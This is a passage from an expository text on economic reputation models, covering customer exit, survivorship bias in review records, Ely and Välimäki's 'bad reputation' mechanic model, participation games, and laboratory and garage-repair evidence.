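a = 1/3 + (2/3)a².

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. A hard-working firm's surplus tends to rise, so there is a positive chance that it never falls below its starting point, which rules out 1. The probability is therefore 1/2. To lose its customers, the firm must suffer *k* such falls, which has probability

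(1/2)ᵏ.

The firm has a 50% chance of losing its customers if they leave at a deficit of one, and a 12.5% chance if they wait for a deficit of three. The discount factor doesn't appear in the calculation, so a patient firm is as likely to lose its customers as an impatient one.

Patience can even make the loss look worse. Suppose the firm earns 1 in each period until its customers leave and 0 afterwards. The table gives the firm's expected average payoff if it always works.

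| Deficit at which customers leave | Chance that they ever leave | Payoff, δ = 0.9 | Payoff, δ = 0.99 | Payoff as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the record continued whatever customers did, patience made early bad luck matter less. Patience doesn't help when customers can leave, because early bad luck can drive them away permanently, and a more patient firm gives more weight to the empty periods that follow.

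The law of large numbers still holds. If reviews continued forever, the share of good ones would converge to two-thirds with probability one, and good reviews would eventually outnumber bad ones by any given margin. Even the firms that customers abandon would all have built convincing records if customers had stayed.

But the law concerns the average of an endless sample, and it allows for bad luck along the way. Customers who leave once bad reviews outnumber good ones by three end the sample when the firm's luck is at its worst. The firm might have no good reviews and three bad ones, or one good and four bad, and no later reviews arrive to correct that impression. Most of the danger also comes early, when averages are still unreliable. With *k* equal to 3, more than nine in ten of the firms that ever lose their customers do so within the first 20 reviews.

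Mailath and Samuelson picture customers' beliefs in a similar model as a ladder. A good review moves the firm up one rung and a bad one moves it down. If customers always stay, a hard-working firm can slip any number of rungs and climb back. If customers can leave, a firm that falls below a certain rung can't recover.

### How initial trust protects the firm

The value of *k* need not be arbitrary. In the purchase game, a customer buys if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. Suppose that reviews are again right two times in three, and that customers think the firm either always works or always shirks. Each bad review then halves the odds that the firm always works, so the number of bad reviews it can get before customers stop buying depends on how much they trust it at the start.

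If they start at 60%, the odds are 3 to 2, and they leave at a deficit of one. A firm that always works then has a 50% chance of losing them. If they start at 90%, they leave at a deficit of four, and the chance falls to about 6%. If they start at 99%, they leave at a deficit of seven, and the chance is below 1%.

A similar limit holds for reviews of any accuracy. It depends on the ratio of the record's probability if the firm always shirks to its probability if the firm always works. Customers who start out 90% sure that the firm works have odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio must reach at least 9 before they leave. For a firm that works, the ratio averages 1 over all possible records, however long the record is. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching 9, so these customers abandon a hard-working firm with a probability of at most about 11%.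 For customers who start at 99%, the limit is about 1%.

So exit does little harm to a firm that starts with plenty of trust. The original theorem requires much less trust, only a tiny initial probability of commitment. A patient firm with a reputation of 1% can win over customers who keep buying something, but it may never make a sale if customers who expect shirking buy nothing.

These figures also assume that the firm's habits are fixed. If customers think a normal firm sometimes works, they learn less about the firm's type from a bad review, and their reaction depends on the equilibrium.

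### Why survivors' records look too good

Firms with worse records are more likely to leave, so the remaining records give too favorable a picture of the firms that started. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*, study this kind of turnover in a competitive industry where consumers see noisy signals of what firms have done.

To see the size of the distortion, suppose that customers leave at a deficit of one, and look only at firms still in business after three reviews. Each must have had a good first review and at least one more good review. About 59% of hard-working firms survive this long, and on average 83% of the survivors' reviews are good, compared with a true rate of 67%. Only about 19% of firms that always shirk survive, and on average 73% of the survivors' reviews are good, more than double the true rate of 33%.

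An observer who took these averages at face value would overrate both kinds of firm and would see a gap of 10 percentage points between them instead of 33. Exit also removes far more shirkers than hard workers, which makes the surviving firms better on average than the original group. The average record exaggerates the survivors' quality, but an observer would be right to infer from it that they are better than the firms that left.

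A customer who reads one firm's complete record and applies Bayes' rule avoids this error. Two good reviews and a bad one are twice as likely from a hard-working firm as from a shirking one, whether or not customers would have left after a different record. The bias affects people who compare averages across surviving firms. Those averages also omit hard-working firms that closed after one bad review.

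### What buyers do after a bad experience

Disappointed buyers may leave without telling anyone why. Suppose one in five of a seller's customers on an online marketplace is disappointed and quits the site without writing a review. If every satisfied customer writes one, the seller's reviews are all good, even though a fifth of its sales went badly.

Here the missing reviews make a careless seller look better than it is, whereas in the earlier calculation they hurt a hard-working one. The site's honest sellers also lose these buyers, and the calculation for a single firm leaves out that loss.

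Customers may also leave a firm and later return. Fujiwara-Greve, Greve and Jonsson (2016), in *Asymmetry of Customer Loss and Recovery Under Endogenous Partnerships*, give the example of Audi, which faced allegations in the United States in 1986 that its cars accelerated without warning. By about 1989, investigations had established that drivers' mistakes caused most of the incidents, but Audi's US sales took 15 years to return to their 1985 level. Car owners typically buy again after about eight years, so the delay was long even for this market.

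Their model explains how customers can leave quickly and return slowly even though every firm always works hard. New consumers choose a firm at random and stay until they get a bad signal. They may then switch to another firm, again at random, and the original firm can recover them only after a rival has had bad luck too. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues also present data on a seller with a bad image whose customers left quickly and came back slowly, even though it had performed no worse than its rivals.

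In this model, exit does not destroy the value of trade. A firm that loses customers through bad luck gains others from unlucky rivals, and over time these movements cancel out. Exit does much more damage when customers have no other firm to go to, or when the firm can't survive until they return.

### How firms behave when exit is near

So far the firm has always worked hard and exit has only limited what customers learn about it, but exit can also change how the firm behaves. In the earlier calculation, suppose δ is 0.999 and shirking earns the firm 2 instead of 1 in the current period. If one more bad review would drive its customers away, shirking once costs the firm far more in expected future sales than it gains today. If it is nine or more bad reviews away from losing them, the risk is small enough that it prefers to shirk. When customers follow this fixed rule, the threat of exit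 motivates the firm most when it is close to losing them.

The reverse can happen when effort takes time to pay off. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies a firm that invests in the quality of its product and decides when to leave the market. If the firm is as unsure of its quality as its customers are, it stops investing as its reputation approaches the level at which it would exit, because it doesn't expect to survive long enough to benefit.

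According to Mailath and Samuelson, whether a firm can sustain a reputation when customers may leave depends on how it acts when it is about to lose them. The risk that they leave can support its reputation if it responds by serving them better. But if it serves them worse, as when a mechanic chooses the wrong repair because the right one would look dishonest, customers who foresee this have a reason to leave even earlier.

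## How fear of losing customers can destroy trade

A mechanic who is afraid of looking dishonest may choose the wrong repair on purpose, and customers who expect this may never hire him. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which this fear destroys all trade, even though the mechanic almost certainly wants exactly what his customers want.

### The mechanic and his customers

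The mechanic meets a new customer in every period. Her car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and she can't tell which. If she hires him, he finds out what the car needs and chooses a repair. The right repair gives each of them *u* and the wrong one gives each −*w*, where the loss *w* is larger than the gain *u*. If she stays away, both get 0. In the examples below, *u* is 1 and *w* is 2.

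| How the mechanic chooses | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|
| The right repair for each car | 1 |
| A tune-up for every car | −0.5 |
| A new engine for every car | −0.5 |
| The wrong repair for each car | −2 |

Later customers see which repairs the mechanic has made, but not what the cars needed or whether the repairs worked.

If customers are certain that the mechanic has these payoffs, honest repair is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Customers hire him whatever his record, so he has no reason to accept a payoff of −2 instead of 1, and both sides earn 1 in every period. Unlike the firm in the product-choice game, he needs no future reward to act honestly.

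Now suppose there is a small chance that the mechanic is a bad type who replaces every engine. In the product-choice game, a small chance that the firm is a type committed to high effort guarantees a patient firm a minimum payoff. Here, as Mailath and Samuelson point out, the small chance of a bad type instead limits the normal mechanic to a surprisingly low payoff.

### How trade unravels

Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that a mechanic is bad, and customers expect a normal mechanic to repair honestly. A normal mechanic then replaces the engine in half of all cars, while a bad one replaces it in every car. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, and a single tune-up proves that he is normal.

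A customer with these expectations hires the mechanic if she thinks the chance that he is bad is at most two-thirds. After seven engine replacements and no tune-ups, that chance is 56%. After eight, it is 72%, so nobody hires him. Trade then ends for good, because without customers he has no way to change anyone's mind.

The first eight cars an honest mechanic sees will all need new engines only once in 256 times. If he accepted that risk, almost all the value of trade would survive.

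But suppose he has already replaced seven engines, and the eighth car also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a needless tune-up, he loses 2 today but proves that he is normal, and can earn 1 in every later period. A patient mechanic chooses the tune-up. He also does a tune-up when the car needs one, so after seven replacements a normal mechanic gives every car a tune-up.

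The eighth customer can predict that, regardless of what her car needs, a normal mechanic would give her a tune-up and a bad one would give her a new engine. Her expected payoff is −0.5 in either case, so she stays away however much she trusts him.

Seven replacements are therefore enough to end trade. After six, one more replacement would lose the mechanic all his customers, so he would give the next car a tune-up, and the seventh customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies after five replacements, after four, and so on back to the start, where a single replacement would lose him all his customers. He would therefore give the first car a tune-up whatever it needed, so neither the first customer nor anyone else hires him, even though customers remain 99% sure that he shares their interests.

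The argument still holds if customers start with less doubt, but it takes more steps. If the chance of a bad mechanic were one in a million, customers who expected honest repair would leave only after 21 replacements in a row, and the argument would take 21 steps instead of eight.

### How patient the mechanic must be

At the critical point, replacing a worn-out engine gives the mechanic a discounted average payoff of (1 − δ)*u*, because he earns *u* once and then nothing. A needless tune-up gives him −(1 − δ)*w* + δ*u* if customers always hire him afterwards. He prefers the tune-up if

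δu > (1 − δ)(u + w),

which rearranges to

δ > (u + w)/(2u + w).

With *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, the cut-off is 3/4.

The simpler of two theorems about this game assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be normal. Under this assumption, if δ is above the cut-off, customers who start out unsure of the mechanic's type never hire him in any Nash equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, treats the assumption as a form of renegotiation-proofness, meaning that once customers know the mechanic is normal, the two sides do not keep an arrangement that hurts them both.

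The unravelling above started from customers who expected honest repair, but the proof covers every pattern of behaviour. Suppose customers sometimes hire the mechanic, and consider the upper limit on how likely he can be to be bad before they stop (strictly, the least upper bound of the probabilities at which they hire him). A customer hires him only if she expects a normal mechanic to do tune-ups reasonably often, which with these payoffs means on at least one visit in six. An engine replacement therefore multiplies the odds that he is bad by at least 6/5. If the probability that he is bad is already close to the limit, one more replacement takes it past the limit and ends trade. A patient normal mechanic would then do a tune-up whatever the car needed, so no customer would hire him. This contradicts the assumption that customers hire him so close to the limit.

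Wolitzky notes that the simple theorem also holds if the bad mechanic plans ahead instead of following a fixed rule. This mechanic earns 1 for every engine he replaces, but could do a tune-up to improve his reputation.

Trade can survive when the mechanic's discount factor is below the cut-off. A mechanic with a discount factor of 0.7 would rather replace the eighth engine and lose his customers than do a needless tune-up. Customers can therefore trust him until eight replacements in a row drive them away. If the initial chance of a bad type is 1%, he earns 0.9998 on average, while a mechanic with a discount factor of 0.8 earns nothing.

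In the earlier reputation results, more patience helped because a patient firm was willing to bear losses while customers learned to trust it. A patient mechanic is just as willing to invest in his reputation, but he does so by making a bad repair, which also harms the current customer. Doing a tune-up when the car needs a new engine leaves him worse off by 3 today, however patient he is, while the value of keeping his customers increases with the weight he gives the future. Customers can trust an impatient mechanic because he won't choose the wrong repair to impress future customers.

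### When customers abandon a mechanic they trust

Some trade is possible without the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be normal. Suppose the first customer hires the mechanic, nobody hires him again if he replaces her engine, and exactly three more customers hire him if he does a tune-up. When the first car needs an engine, he would lose 2 by doing a tune-up instead and then earn at most 1 from each of the three later jobs, for a total of at most 1. Replacing the engine earns him 1 at once, so he is willing to repair honestly.

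Customers eventually desert even a mechanic they know to be normal, because they expect him to give any further car a tune-up regardless of what it needs. They are right to expect this if later customers would come back only after seeing a tune-up, since a patient mechanic would then perform one to win them back.

In this equilibrium, he gets one job for certain and three more with probability one half, or 2.5 on average. As δ approaches 1, these jobs make up a smaller share of the value of his whole future. His discounted average payoff is at most 2.5(1 − δ), which is 0.025 if δ is 0.99.

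Ely and Välimäki's main theorem shows that, for any positive initial chance of a bad type, the normal mechanic's best equilibrium payoff tends to 0 as δ approaches 1.

A short calculation shows why. Let *V* be the mechanic's payoff in an equilibrium where the current customer hires him. Let *V*ₑ be his continuation payoff after an engine replacement and *V*ₜ his continuation payoff after a tune-up. The customer hires him only if a normal mechanic is at least sometimes willing to replace an engine that needs replacing. This requires

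δ(Vₜ − Vₑ) ≤ 3(1 − δ),

because a needless tune-up costs him 3 today. Proof of good character therefore can't be worth much more to him than another engine replacement. Half of all cars need a tune-up, so he gains this limited advantage about half the time, and

V ≤ (1 − δ) + 1.5(1 − δ) + δVₑ = 2.5(1 − δ) + δVₑ.

The same inequality applies the next time someone hires him after an engine replacement, so each such job adds at most 2.5(1 − δ). If customers initially see a 1% chance that he is bad, and each replacement raises the odds by at least a fifth, at most 30 customers can hire him before he either does a tune-up or loses his customers for good. His payoff is therefore at most 75(1 − δ), which is 0.075 if δ is 0.999 and 0.0075 if δ is 0.9999. It would be 1 if customers were certain that he was normal.

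Ely and colleagues note that the counting step closely resembles the original reputation argument. Here, though, the surprises are engine replacements, and after a limited number of them customers leave instead of starting to trust the mechanic. The limit again depends on the logarithm of the initial probability and not on patience. Lowering the chance of a bad type to one in a million raises the limit only from 30 jobs to 80, and the ceiling on the mechanic's payoff at a discount factor of 0.999 is still 0.2.

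### Why shared interests do not help

The normal mechanic wants the same repair for each car as its owner does. But the next customer can't tell a needed engine replacement from a needless one, so the right repair can make the mechanic look bad. He does the wrong repair because it is the only way to distinguish himself from a bad mechanic.

Wolitzky traces the idea to Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 work on herding in financial markets. In their model, a financial adviser is paid more for appearing well informed. If one asset is much more likely than the other to be the right purchase, recommending the unlikely one suggests less ability, so the adviser can't always report an honest opinion. Morris (2001) instead derived the concern for reputation from a wish for later influence. His adviser either shares the listener's aims or always favours one action. The adviser and listener interact twice,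 and both kinds of adviser care much more about the second occasion. In the only equilibrium, the first round of advice is worthless, because each kind of adviser would otherwise make whichever recommendation improved their reputation.

For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover researchers to auto repair garages with a test vehicle and found that too little and too much repair were both widespread. In matched pairs of visits, they posed as either one-time or likely repeat customers, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results. This is evidence that reputation may fail to discipline mechanics, but not that it makes them worse, since carelessness or greed could also explain the errors. The experiment also varied whether the same customer might return, while the mechanic in the model worries about strangers who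 can read his record.

### Customers who come back

At the critical point, a customer who hires the mechanic loses 0.5 on average. If he did a tune-up, later customers would learn that he is normal, but she won't be there to benefit, so she doesn't hire him.

A long-lived customer could accept this loss in order to test the mechanic. Suppose the same customer faces him every period and both have a discount factor of 0.99. She hires him once, expecting a normal mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. If he does, she keeps hiring him and he repairs honestly from then on. If he replaces the engine, she leaves for good. The test lowers her discounted average payoff by only 0.005, and success adds 0.99, so she would take the risk even if she thought he had only a 1% chance of being normal. If there is instead a 1% chance that he is a bad type, the normal mechanic earns 0.985 in this equilibrium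 and the customer expects about 0.975. The normal mechanic's fear of losing her still leads to a needless tune-up half the time, but only on the first visit.

Ely and Välimäki likewise show that such losses can be avoided in models where all parties have long-run objectives. But a long-lived customer does not always prevent them. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, study a principal who pays a cost in each period that she continues the relationship, such as a reader deciding whether to keep visiting a news site. A good site sometimes has a sound story, sometimes a risky one that may turn out to be false, and sometimes nothing. A bad site never has anything true to publish. Both types want to keep the reader for as long as possible. One true story proves that a site is good, so a good site is tempted to publish risky stories as well as sound ones.

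If the reader is very patient, she may put up with this while she learns about the site. If she is only moderately patient, the testing may not be worth it to her. Deb and colleagues show that if she would also give a proven site at least some further visits, the only equilibrium outcome is that she never visits. This holds however patient the site is, and can hold even when she is almost certain that the site is good.

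The relationship can work if both sides expect to end it once the site has proved itself, because a true story then brings no future visits and the site has less reason to gamble. Deb and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how term limits, which force out even politicians who have proved to be good, can improve politicians' decisions. Similarly, customers in the earlier example kept the mechanic honest by hiring him only three more times after he proved he was normal.

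### When customers learn whether the repair was right

If later customers could see what each car had needed, an honest mechanic could replace several worn-out engines in a row without hurting his reputation. Honest and dishonest mechanics both replace an engine when the car needs it, so a necessary replacement would not change customers' beliefs about him. Only a needless replacement would count against him, and an honest mechanic never makes one.

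Slightly inaccurate information does not solve the problem. Suppose customers learn after each replacement whether the car needed it, but the report is wrong 5% of the time. A report that the replacement was needless is 20 times as likely if the mechanic is bad as if he is honest. One false report about an honest mechanic would raise customers' estimate of the chance that he is bad from 1% to about 17%, and a second would raise it to about 80%, enough to drive them away. Even a report that the replacement was needed counts slightly against him. He can still avoid these risks by doing a tune-up, so the unravelling starts again. Ely and colleagues, who later worked out which other games behave this way, find that the harm persists unless the information about results is perfectly accurate.

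Competition can make honest treatment possible even when customers never learn what earlier customers needed. *Experts and Their Records* describes a market with many long-lived experts and short-lived customers. Some treatments are more profitable than others, and customers see only which treatments each expert has performed in the past. If all the experts have the same payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which they always choose the treatment the customer would prefer. New customers tend to go to experts who have performed less profitable treatments, so an expert who gives up profit today gets more business later. If experts' payoffs are private information, experts can't be truthful all the time, but those who are patient enough may be truthful almost always.

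### When a few customers never leave

A mechanic who loses all his customers also loses his means of winning them back. As in the purchase game, a few customers who always buy would solve this problem. Suppose that one customer in 20 always hires the mechanic, perhaps because no other garage is near, and that, as before, the others hire him once they know he is normal. He can then wait for one of these captive customers, which takes 20 periods on average, and show that he is normal by giving her car a tune-up whatever it needs. Even if everyone else stays away until then, this plan earns him about 0.83 if δ is 0.99 and 0.98 if δ is 0.999. The captive customer bears an average loss of 0.5, which the other customers could avoid by not hiring him.

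## When optional participation makes reputation harmful

The mechanic loses his customers because an honest repair can look like a dishonest one and customers who stay away learn nothing more about him. Other professions share both features. For example, a surgeon who rightly operates may look like one who operates on everybody, and patients who go elsewhere never find out which kind they avoided. Ely and colleagues work out which games produce the same harm.

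In the participation games introduced earlier, customers take part only if they think a "friendly" action, such as honest repair, is likely enough. "Bad signals" are most likely after unfriendly actions, but friendly actions sometimes produce them too, as when an honest mechanic replaces a worn-out engine. A "temptation" is an action that makes bad signals less likely, such as giving every car a tune-up. It appeals to the player because it protects their record, even if it brings no immediate gain.

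### The conditions stated precisely

Let Pr(*y* | *a*) be the chance of signal *y* when a customer takes part and the long-lived player chooses action *a*. The definitions below assume one customer per period.

- A set *F* of actions is friendly if there is a number γ above 0 such that customers take part only when they expect some action in *F* with probability at least γ. With the mechanic's earlier payoffs, *F* contains only honest repair and γ is 1/3, because any other way of choosing repairs costs the customer at least 0.5 on average.
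- A set *N* of actions outside *F* is unfriendly. The bad signals are ones that every action in *N* makes more likely than any action outside *N* does.
- A friendly action *f* is vulnerable to a temptation *d* if there are positive numbers ρ and σ such that Pr(*y* | *d*) ≤ Pr(*y* | *f*) − ρ for every bad signal, and Pr(*y* | *d*) ≥ (1 + σ)Pr(*y* | *f*) for every other signal that can follow when a customer takes part. The temptation must also cost the player no more than *f* when customers stay away.

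The condition on costs matters for advisers who prepare before clients decide whether to come. Suppose a stockbroker doesn't want to look like one who always announces good times. If a convincing false report of bad times costs more to prepare than an honest report, the broker's situation does not meet the definition.

A participation game is a bad reputation game if every enforceable friendly action is vulnerable to a temptation and exit is the worst thing that customers can do to the player. An action is enforceable if no other action produces the same signals and gives the player a higher immediate payoff. If such an alternative existed, the player would always switch to it. In one of Ely and colleagues' examples, customers can exit in two ways, which give the player payoffs of 0 and −2. The temptation sometimes produces a signal that triggers the harsher exit permanently, and this threat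 keeps the player choosing the friendly action.

Set the player's payoff from exit at 0. The theorem says that if unfriendly commitment types have some positive probability and friendly ones are rare enough, the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at most

C(1 − δ),

where *C* depends on the game and on customers' initial beliefs but not on δ. As the player becomes more patient, even the best equilibrium becomes no better than having no customers. The proof extends the counting argument for the mechanic.

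### Teaching evaluations

In one of Ely and colleagues' examples, students can choose whether to take a teacher's class. The teacher teaches well or poorly, and either collects student evaluations honestly or manipulates them. Later students see only whether the evaluations were good. A good evaluation adds 2 per student to the teacher's payoff, and teaching well subtracts 1. If manipulation subtracts 2, the possible choices compare as follows.

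| Teaching | Evaluations | Chance of a good evaluation | Teacher's payoff per student | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Honest | 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Poor | Honest | 10% | 0.2 | −1 |
| Good | Manipulated | 100% | −1 | 1 |
| Poor | Manipulated | 100% | 0 | −1 |

If students are certain that the teacher has these payoffs, the teacher teaches well, collects the evaluations honestly and earns 0.8. Now suppose there is a small chance that the teacher is a bad type who always teaches poorly and collects honest evaluations. Poor evaluations are then a bad signal, and even a good teacher gets them in one class out of ten.

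Good teaching with manipulated evaluations would attract students, but it isn't enforceable, because a teacher who manipulates gets a good evaluation whatever happens in class and so gains by teaching poorly. That leaves good teaching with honest evaluations, and poor teaching with manipulated evaluations is a temptation for it. A teacher who is one poor evaluation away from losing the class would give in to that temptation, and students who foresee this stay away. The theorem then implies that a very patient teacher earns almost nothing. Unlike the mechanic, this teacher has no expert knowledge that the students lack, so the harm does not depend on such knowledge.

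Expert advice usually meets the conditions too. It does so whenever clients will consult an adviser only if the adviser makes a particular recommendation in some cases but not others, and later clients see the results imperfectly. For example, patients have little use for a surgeon who always operates or one who never does.

### Games that fail the conditions

The purchase game is a participation game but not a bad reputation game. After a sale, everyone sees how hard the firm worked, so high effort never produces a bad signal. Ely and colleagues prove that no participation game is a bad reputation game if later customers see the action perfectly. Trade can still fail in the purchase game, but the game also has good equilibria, whereas every equilibrium of a bad reputation game is bad for a patient player.

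Noisy signals do not always cause the problem either. Suppose a restaurant's diners accurately report whether their meals were good, and a diner's payoff depends only on the meal. Anything the cook does to avoid bad reports then gives diners better meals. Ely and colleagues prove that a game cannot be a bad reputation game if it has one customer per period and only two possible signals, and those signals fully determine the customer's payoff. They believe, but could not prove, that a patient player can do well in at least one equilibrium of such a game. The teaching example differs because students care about the teaching itself, which later students can't see.

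In some games, the agent chooses an action from a scale, and higher actions make the higher of two signals more likely. Such a game is a bad reputation game only if customers would avoid both an agent who takes the lowest action and one who takes the highest. If customers are happy with one extreme, the agent can improve both the record and the service by moving towards it.

A mechanic could also pay customers to take the risk. With the earlier payoffs, a customer loses an average of 0.5 if the mechanic gives every car the same repair, whether a tune-up or an engine replacement, so a visible gift of 0.5 is enough to bring her in. In the model, the bad type never gives money, so the gift proves that the mechanic is normal, and customers can trust him from then on. A gift too small to attract customers on its own makes no difference. The remedy would be weaker if bad mechanics could also afford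 the gift, because giving it would no longer prove that a mechanic is normal.

### How many honest types it takes

The original mechanic model has only a normal type and a bad type. It omits the type that the standard reputation theorems rely on, which is committed to the Stackelberg action, in this case honest repair. Ely and colleagues add honest commitment types to examine whether this omission causes the harm.

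If honest types are common enough, trade survives. When customers think that at least a third of mechanics are committed to honest repair, the first customer expects to gain even if all other mechanics give every car a tune-up. A normal mechanic can therefore prove that he isn't bad by doing one tune-up, then earn 1 in every later period. With δ at 0.99, his payoff is at least 0.985.

If honest types are rare, they may not help at all. Let μ_F be the initial probability of friendly commitment types and μ_N that of unfriendly ones. The theorem applies if

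μ_F ≤ ε(μ_N/μ_F)^η,

where ε and η are positive constants that depend on the game. For the mechanic, they come to about 0.0016 and 2.58. The table shows how common honest types can be before the theorem stops applying.

| Initial chance of a bad type | Largest chance of an honest type covered | Honest types per bad type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.022% | 2.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 7.9 |
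| 1 in a billion | 0.000005% | 54 |

The honest type has to become likely before it can influence customers, and this takes several engine replacements. Customers hire the mechanic only if they think the chance of an honest repair is at least one third, which means they expect a replacement at least one time in six. By Bayes' rule, a replacement can therefore raise the probability of an honest type at most sixfold. But each replacement also doubles the odds of a bad type against an honest one. If the probability of an honest type starts at one in 100,000, it takes at least six replacements to reach one in six, and by then the odds of a bad type against an honest one have grown by a factor of at least 64.

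Ely and colleagues conclude that the harm arises for almost all sufficiently small doubts about the player's type. For any fixed mix of types that includes some bad ones, the theorem eventually applies as all of them become rarer in the same proportion. The result can therefore hold even when honest types are possible. But the doubts may have to be very small. If there are 100 honest mechanics for every bad one, the condition holds only when honest types are rarer than about one in 90 million. Trade may also fail when honest types are somewhat more common than this, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

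The result therefore still depends on what customers are worried about. It is a serious concern in a trade where nearly everyone responds to incentives and the few who don't are mostly bad, but much less of one where a fair number of people would do honest work regardless of how it affected their reputation.

### When the record cannot stop

Even a small chance that a patient mechanic is the honest type can help him if customers see his repairs in every period. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study a long-lived player whose actions are public but whose information is private. A long record of repairs, for example, shows how often a mechanic replaces engines, but not whether he replaces the right ones. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient player can still secure the Stackelberg payoff if different commitment types produce distinguishable records and the Stackelberg strategy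 is the player's only best way to match actions to private information, given how often each action occurs.

Honest repair passes the second test. Suppose a mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars. He earns an average of 1 per car if he chooses the cars that need it, and less if he chooses any others. Customers who see that half of his repairs are engine replacements can therefore infer that he chose the right cars. If he earned the same extra fee for every new engine and cared about nothing else, he would have no reason to choose the right half, and customers could not judge his honesty from the record.

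The guarantee depends on a continuing supply of evidence while customers are still suspicious, and the mechanic's record stops when they stay away.

### A provider who can fake output

Better information about results does not always remove the harm. In Deb and colleagues' model of a news site, a bad site never has a true story, and the reader learns whether each story was true. A good site's need to prove itself can still keep the reader away, even though the model is not a bad reputation game in Ely and colleagues' sense.

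Suppose each visit subtracts 0.1 from the reader's payoff, a true story adds 1 and a false one subtracts 2. A good site has a sound story on 30% of visits, a risky one on 40% and nothing on the rest. One in five risky stories is true. If the site publishes only sound stories, the reader gains an average of 0.2 per visit. If it publishes the risky ones too, she loses an average of 0.36.

The simplest test is to visit once, then keep returning for ever if the site produces a true story and leave otherwise. If the reader used this test, a good site would publish anything that might be true. Even if she is almost certain that the site is good, the test means a loss of 0.36 and gives her a 38% chance of finding a reliable source. With a discount factor of 0.8, that source is worth a total of 0.8 from the next visit onwards, so the expected benefit is only about 0.30, less than the loss. With a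 discount factor of 0.9, the benefit rises to 0.68 and the test is worth taking. She would then try a site that she thought had about a 24% chance of being good.

Whenever this one-visit test isn't worth taking, the breakdown mentioned earlier occurs, and the reader never visits if a proven site can expect further visits. The less patient reader in the example never visits, even if she is 99.9% sure the site is good. If she were completely sure, she could visit every day and gain 0.2 each time.

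Each disappointing visit lowers the reader's opinion of the site, until one more would make her leave. The next visit is then the site's last chance. A good site would publish every risky story on that visit, just as it would in the one-visit test, so the reader doesn't make it. The previous visit therefore becomes the last chance, and the proof repeats this reasoning for each earlier visit. A long-lived reader can't avoid a last chance by letting her opinion fall more and more slowly, because her opinion can level off only if she expects very few true stories, and then visiting isn't worthwhile.

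A planned ending can avoid this. Suppose the reader leaves at once if her first visit produces a false story, but keeps visiting indefinitely if either of the first two visits produces a true one. Otherwise, she makes a third visit and then leaves for good, whatever happens. The site has nothing to gain from a risky story on the third visit, so it publishes only sound ones. In the example, this makes the plan worthwhile for a reader with a discount factor of 0.8 who is at least about 86% sure that the site is good. The site also holds back risky stories on the first visit, because waiting gives it a better chance of keeping her.

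Subscriptions can help in a similar way. A reader who has paid in advance for a series of visits does not need a reason to return each time, so until the subscription is nearly over, the site can wait for sound stories. Deb and colleagues cite the editor of *Wired*, who reported in 2019 that long-form reporting, essays and guides had attracted subscribers to the magazine's website. This fits the model, but it is one editor's account, and readers may simply prefer to pay for longer articles.

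### Evidence from the laboratory

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested the theory in an experiment that varied whether short-lived players could see a long-lived player's past choices. The theory predicts that a visible record can either help or harm the long-lived player in this setting. In the experiment, reputation seldom did harm, and its benefits were weaker than predicted. When protecting a reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, players acted on that concern.

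The mechanic's honesty breaks down only if he is willing to hurt the current customer to impress later ones. People who refuse to do this behave like honest commitment types, and the experiment suggests that they are not rare.

But a very patient player would have to care an unusual amount about the customer. Suppose the mechanic gives the current customer's loss some weight on top of his own, but gives later customers' payoffs no extra weight. With a discount factor of 0.8, he would refuse to do a needless tune-up if the extra weight were at least a third. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would have to be at least 32. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary kindness can prevent the harm when the future stakes are modest, but weaker evidence about a professional with a whole career to protect.

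### Evidence from repair garages

Car repair inspired the theory. For the undercover visits mentioned earlier, Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru and drained some of its coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. According to *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), only 27 of 40 garages told him about the loose cable and 11 about the low coolant.

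The missed cable is hard to explain as an attempt to look honest. A mechanic who wants to avoid a reputation for expensive repairs should be glad to find a loose cable, which is cheap to fix. Carelessness is a simpler explanation. *Car Mechanics in the Lab* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014) reports that Schneider's visits totaled 91 and that the prospect of repeat business, which had not improved the repairs, did affect diagnosis fees.

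Beck and colleagues' own experiment offers another explanation for needless repairs. They had 96 apprentice mechanics play sellers who learn whether a customer needs a cheap or an expensive service. The experiment paired sellers with new customers at random after each round, so sellers had little chance to build a reputation. In the basic version, the apprentices gave the expensive service to 20% of customers who needed only the cheap one, compared with 6% when students played the sellers. Beck and colleagues suggest the apprentices were following habits from their training. Needless repairs in real garages may therefore have little to do with reputation.

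Customers also bought more often than predicted. In the basic version, they bought half the time, although nobody should have bought if sellers cared only about money. Some sellers were more honest than assumed, but customers were also too trusting and would have done better on average by staying out. Both tendencies would make trade less likely to collapse than in a model where everyone is selfish and correctly predicts what others will do.

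### Inspectors who want their customers back

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002), a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, provides stronger evidence that customers punish bad signals. Most drivers needed a passing certificate every two years, and private garages both inspected cars and sold repairs for those that failed. A garage could therefore profit from failing a car, but it risked losing the driver's future business.

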